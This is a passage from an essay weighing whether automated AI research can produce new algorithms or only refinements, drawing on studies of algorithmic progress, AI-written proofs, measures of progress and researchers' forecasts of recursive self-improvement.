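| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, the shares are based on their logarithms, so a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. The second row refers to a 2022 finding that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Developers who followed an earlier rule had made their models too large for their training data.

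Gundlach and colleagues conclude that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new architectures. However, the 352 figure is a long extrapolation, since their largest Transformer had only 29 million weights. They also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 figure, conflicts with their finding on scale. Its statistical fits to published models attributed almost none of the progress to changes in how quickly performance improves with model size and data.

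Even if the 352 is right, programs that find variants might still find something as valuable. By the definitions used here, the Transformer was a variant. Researchers had published attention in 2014 and residual connections in 2015, and the Transformer's designers combined them and removed the recurrence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. Hindsight makes the right combination look easier to find than it was, but the parts were available.

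Recognising a valuable variant may be harder than producing one. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some changes might reduce performance in small tests but improve it in large ones. The Vision Transformer, for instance, would have scored poorly on the usual proxy tasks. The Transformer was easier to recognise because its modern version far outperformed the LSTM even at the smallest scale they tested.

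### What if automation brings only refinements?

Refinements can add up to large gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, after the Transformer had appeared. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and compared them on easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient.

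If those gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues cite a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for the compute used to train notable models. At that rate, a 44-fold gain equals about 2.7 years of growth in compute, while the 3.7-fold gain from models alone equals about 11 months. Automated researchers who did six years of such work in one year would therefore speed up AI considerably without replacing the Transformer.

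Most of that gain would come from work on data, which architecture searches never attempted. The multiplication may also overstate the total. In small-scale tests by Gundlach and colleagues, multiplying the separate gains from several changes gave a 21.7-fold gain, but making all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

Automation already seems to be speeding up some of this work. Patel cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. After spending three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI use probably explained most of the increase.

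### An algorithm for the cheapest network

Outside machine learning, AI has recently gone beyond refinement. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network at the lowest total cost. If the roads between three towns cost 1, 2 and 3 to build, the minimum spanning tree is the two cheapest roads, because they already connect every town.

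Finding the answer is easy, but researchers wanted to know how fast an algorithm could find it on very large networks. The best earlier method that didn't use random choices took slightly more than linear time, meaning its running time grew a little faster than the number of possible roads. A linear-time method existed, but it relied on random choices. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that finding a linear-time method without randomness had been a huge open problem for decades.

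Khanna and colleagues wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. They verified the result, then simplified and clarified it. Nobody had published such an algorithm, so it can't be a rediscovery. We can't tell from their statement whether its main ideas are new mechanisms or an unpublished combination of old ones.

On the same day, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s and an algebraic relative of the question whether P equals NP. Aaronson's first impression was that both proofs take a difficult new step and then finish with diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book".

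### Does a checkable goal make invention easier?

Proofs are much easier to check than architectures. A correct proof about an algorithm covers networks of every size, but a test of an architecture covers one dataset and one scale, and training noise can hide the result. A mathematical problem also has a target that people have already chosen.

But a checkable goal isn't enough to produce new ideas. AutoML-Zero had a precise score and could test thousands of programs per second, and it still returned known techniques. One difference is that the models behind the new proofs can read and reason. Another is that solving an open problem requires a result that nobody has found, while a search for higher accuracy rewards a rediscovery as much as an invention. Developers could give research agents stricter goals, such as beating the best published design by a wide margin with the same amount of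 compute.

A study of computer hardware partly tests how far a well-defined problem helps. In *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, Sankaralingam (2026) took problems from published papers on chip design, removed the solutions, and gave the problems to language models. Of 165 runs, 32% arrived at the published solution and 64% at a valid alternative. Sankaralingam, a researcher at Nvidia, concludes that stating the problem is the hard part, since solutions follow from a well-stated problem. But the models may have seen the papers in training, and a valid alternative isn't necessarily new or better.

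A recent physics paper shows what can happen without a clear test. It claimed a quantum theory of gravity and credited GPT-6 Astra. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim (2026) argues that the paper used a framework whose original version had stalled in the 1980s, and that it solved none of the big problems from that time. This is only one paper, and its human author may have chosen the framework.

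Patel argues that AI research is closer to the favourable case. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either, and that machine learning depends even less on those abilities. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want a recipe that works, so they gain more from trying many combinations of known ideas.

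The researcher Cindy Wu objected that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggests several measures, including the loss on text held back from training and how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen.

Loss is easy to measure but can be misleading. Zhao and colleagues found that replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average benchmark accuracy by 16 points. In the other direction, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss after their initial training but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. An agent judged only by loss would have rated the sigmoid almost as good as the softmax and missed most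 of o3's improvement.

Using several measures would reduce this problem, so Wu's objection doesn't rule out automated AI research. It does mean that confirming a success in machine learning takes longer than checking a proof, especially if the benefit appears only at large scale.

### What researchers expect

In 2019, before AutoML-Zero, Jeff Clune proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would search for network architectures and learning algorithms and also generate the environments in which AI systems learn. He argued that this might eventually work better than designing each part by hand, and cited evolution on Earth as proof that such a process can produce intelligence. The searches described here didn't test his full proposal, because they usually automated one part and kept the tasks fixed. DiscoGen comes closer to generating the environments, since it can produce billions of different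 research tasks.

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods that use growing computing power, especially search and learning, eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. The Vision Transformer fits this argument well, since it dropped the assumptions built into convolutions and outperformed convolutional networks once it had enough data, although people designed it. AutoML-Zero supports the argument less well, because it removed much of the human knowledge and mostly rediscovered pieces of it. But Sutton's claim is about the long run, and one project from 2020 can't refute it.

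Forecasters disagree about what a history of small improvements implies. In a 2021 discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, who all write about the future of AI, Rob Bensinger questioned the role of the premise that innovations almost always have a low impact. He said that whether a much better algorithm is within reach is "just a fact about the physical world". Past results can't settle that, but they give some idea of how often a search finds a much better algorithm.

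Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and then to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year. Refinements, data and reinforcement learning produced much of the known progress in that period, so this doesn't require a replacement for the Transformer. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, which would be closer to a change of method.

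Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will improve itself, through better software alone, fast enough to make about ten years of progress in six months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In Epoch AI's *disagreements on agi timelines*, Erdil had acknowledged being too pessimistic about mathematics in 2023.

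Recent data from OpenAI is compatible with either view. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of data from its codebase has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. More compute, better data and better algorithms could all contribute, so the faster decline isn't direct evidence of automated discovery.

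Much of the disagreement concerns how far better algorithms can go without more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two simple models of capability $C$, given the quality of algorithms $A$ and the amount of training compute $T$:

$$C = A \cdot T \qquad \text{or} \qquad C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

If $A$ and $T$ are both 100, each formula gives 10,000. Making the algorithms ten times better raises the first result to 100,000 but leaves the second unchanged until compute grows too. The second formula is a deliberately extreme version of what Gundlach and colleagues found. They also suggest that people may have developed algorithms for large scales because compute kept growing. In that case, automated researchers with a fixed supply of compute might look for and find different improvements.

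In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) agrees that such algorithms make rapid self-improvement less likely, but expects the effect to be small. Davidson guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and compute grows too little in that time to distort the result much. The companies haven't published the measurements that would confirm this, and Davidson asks them to.
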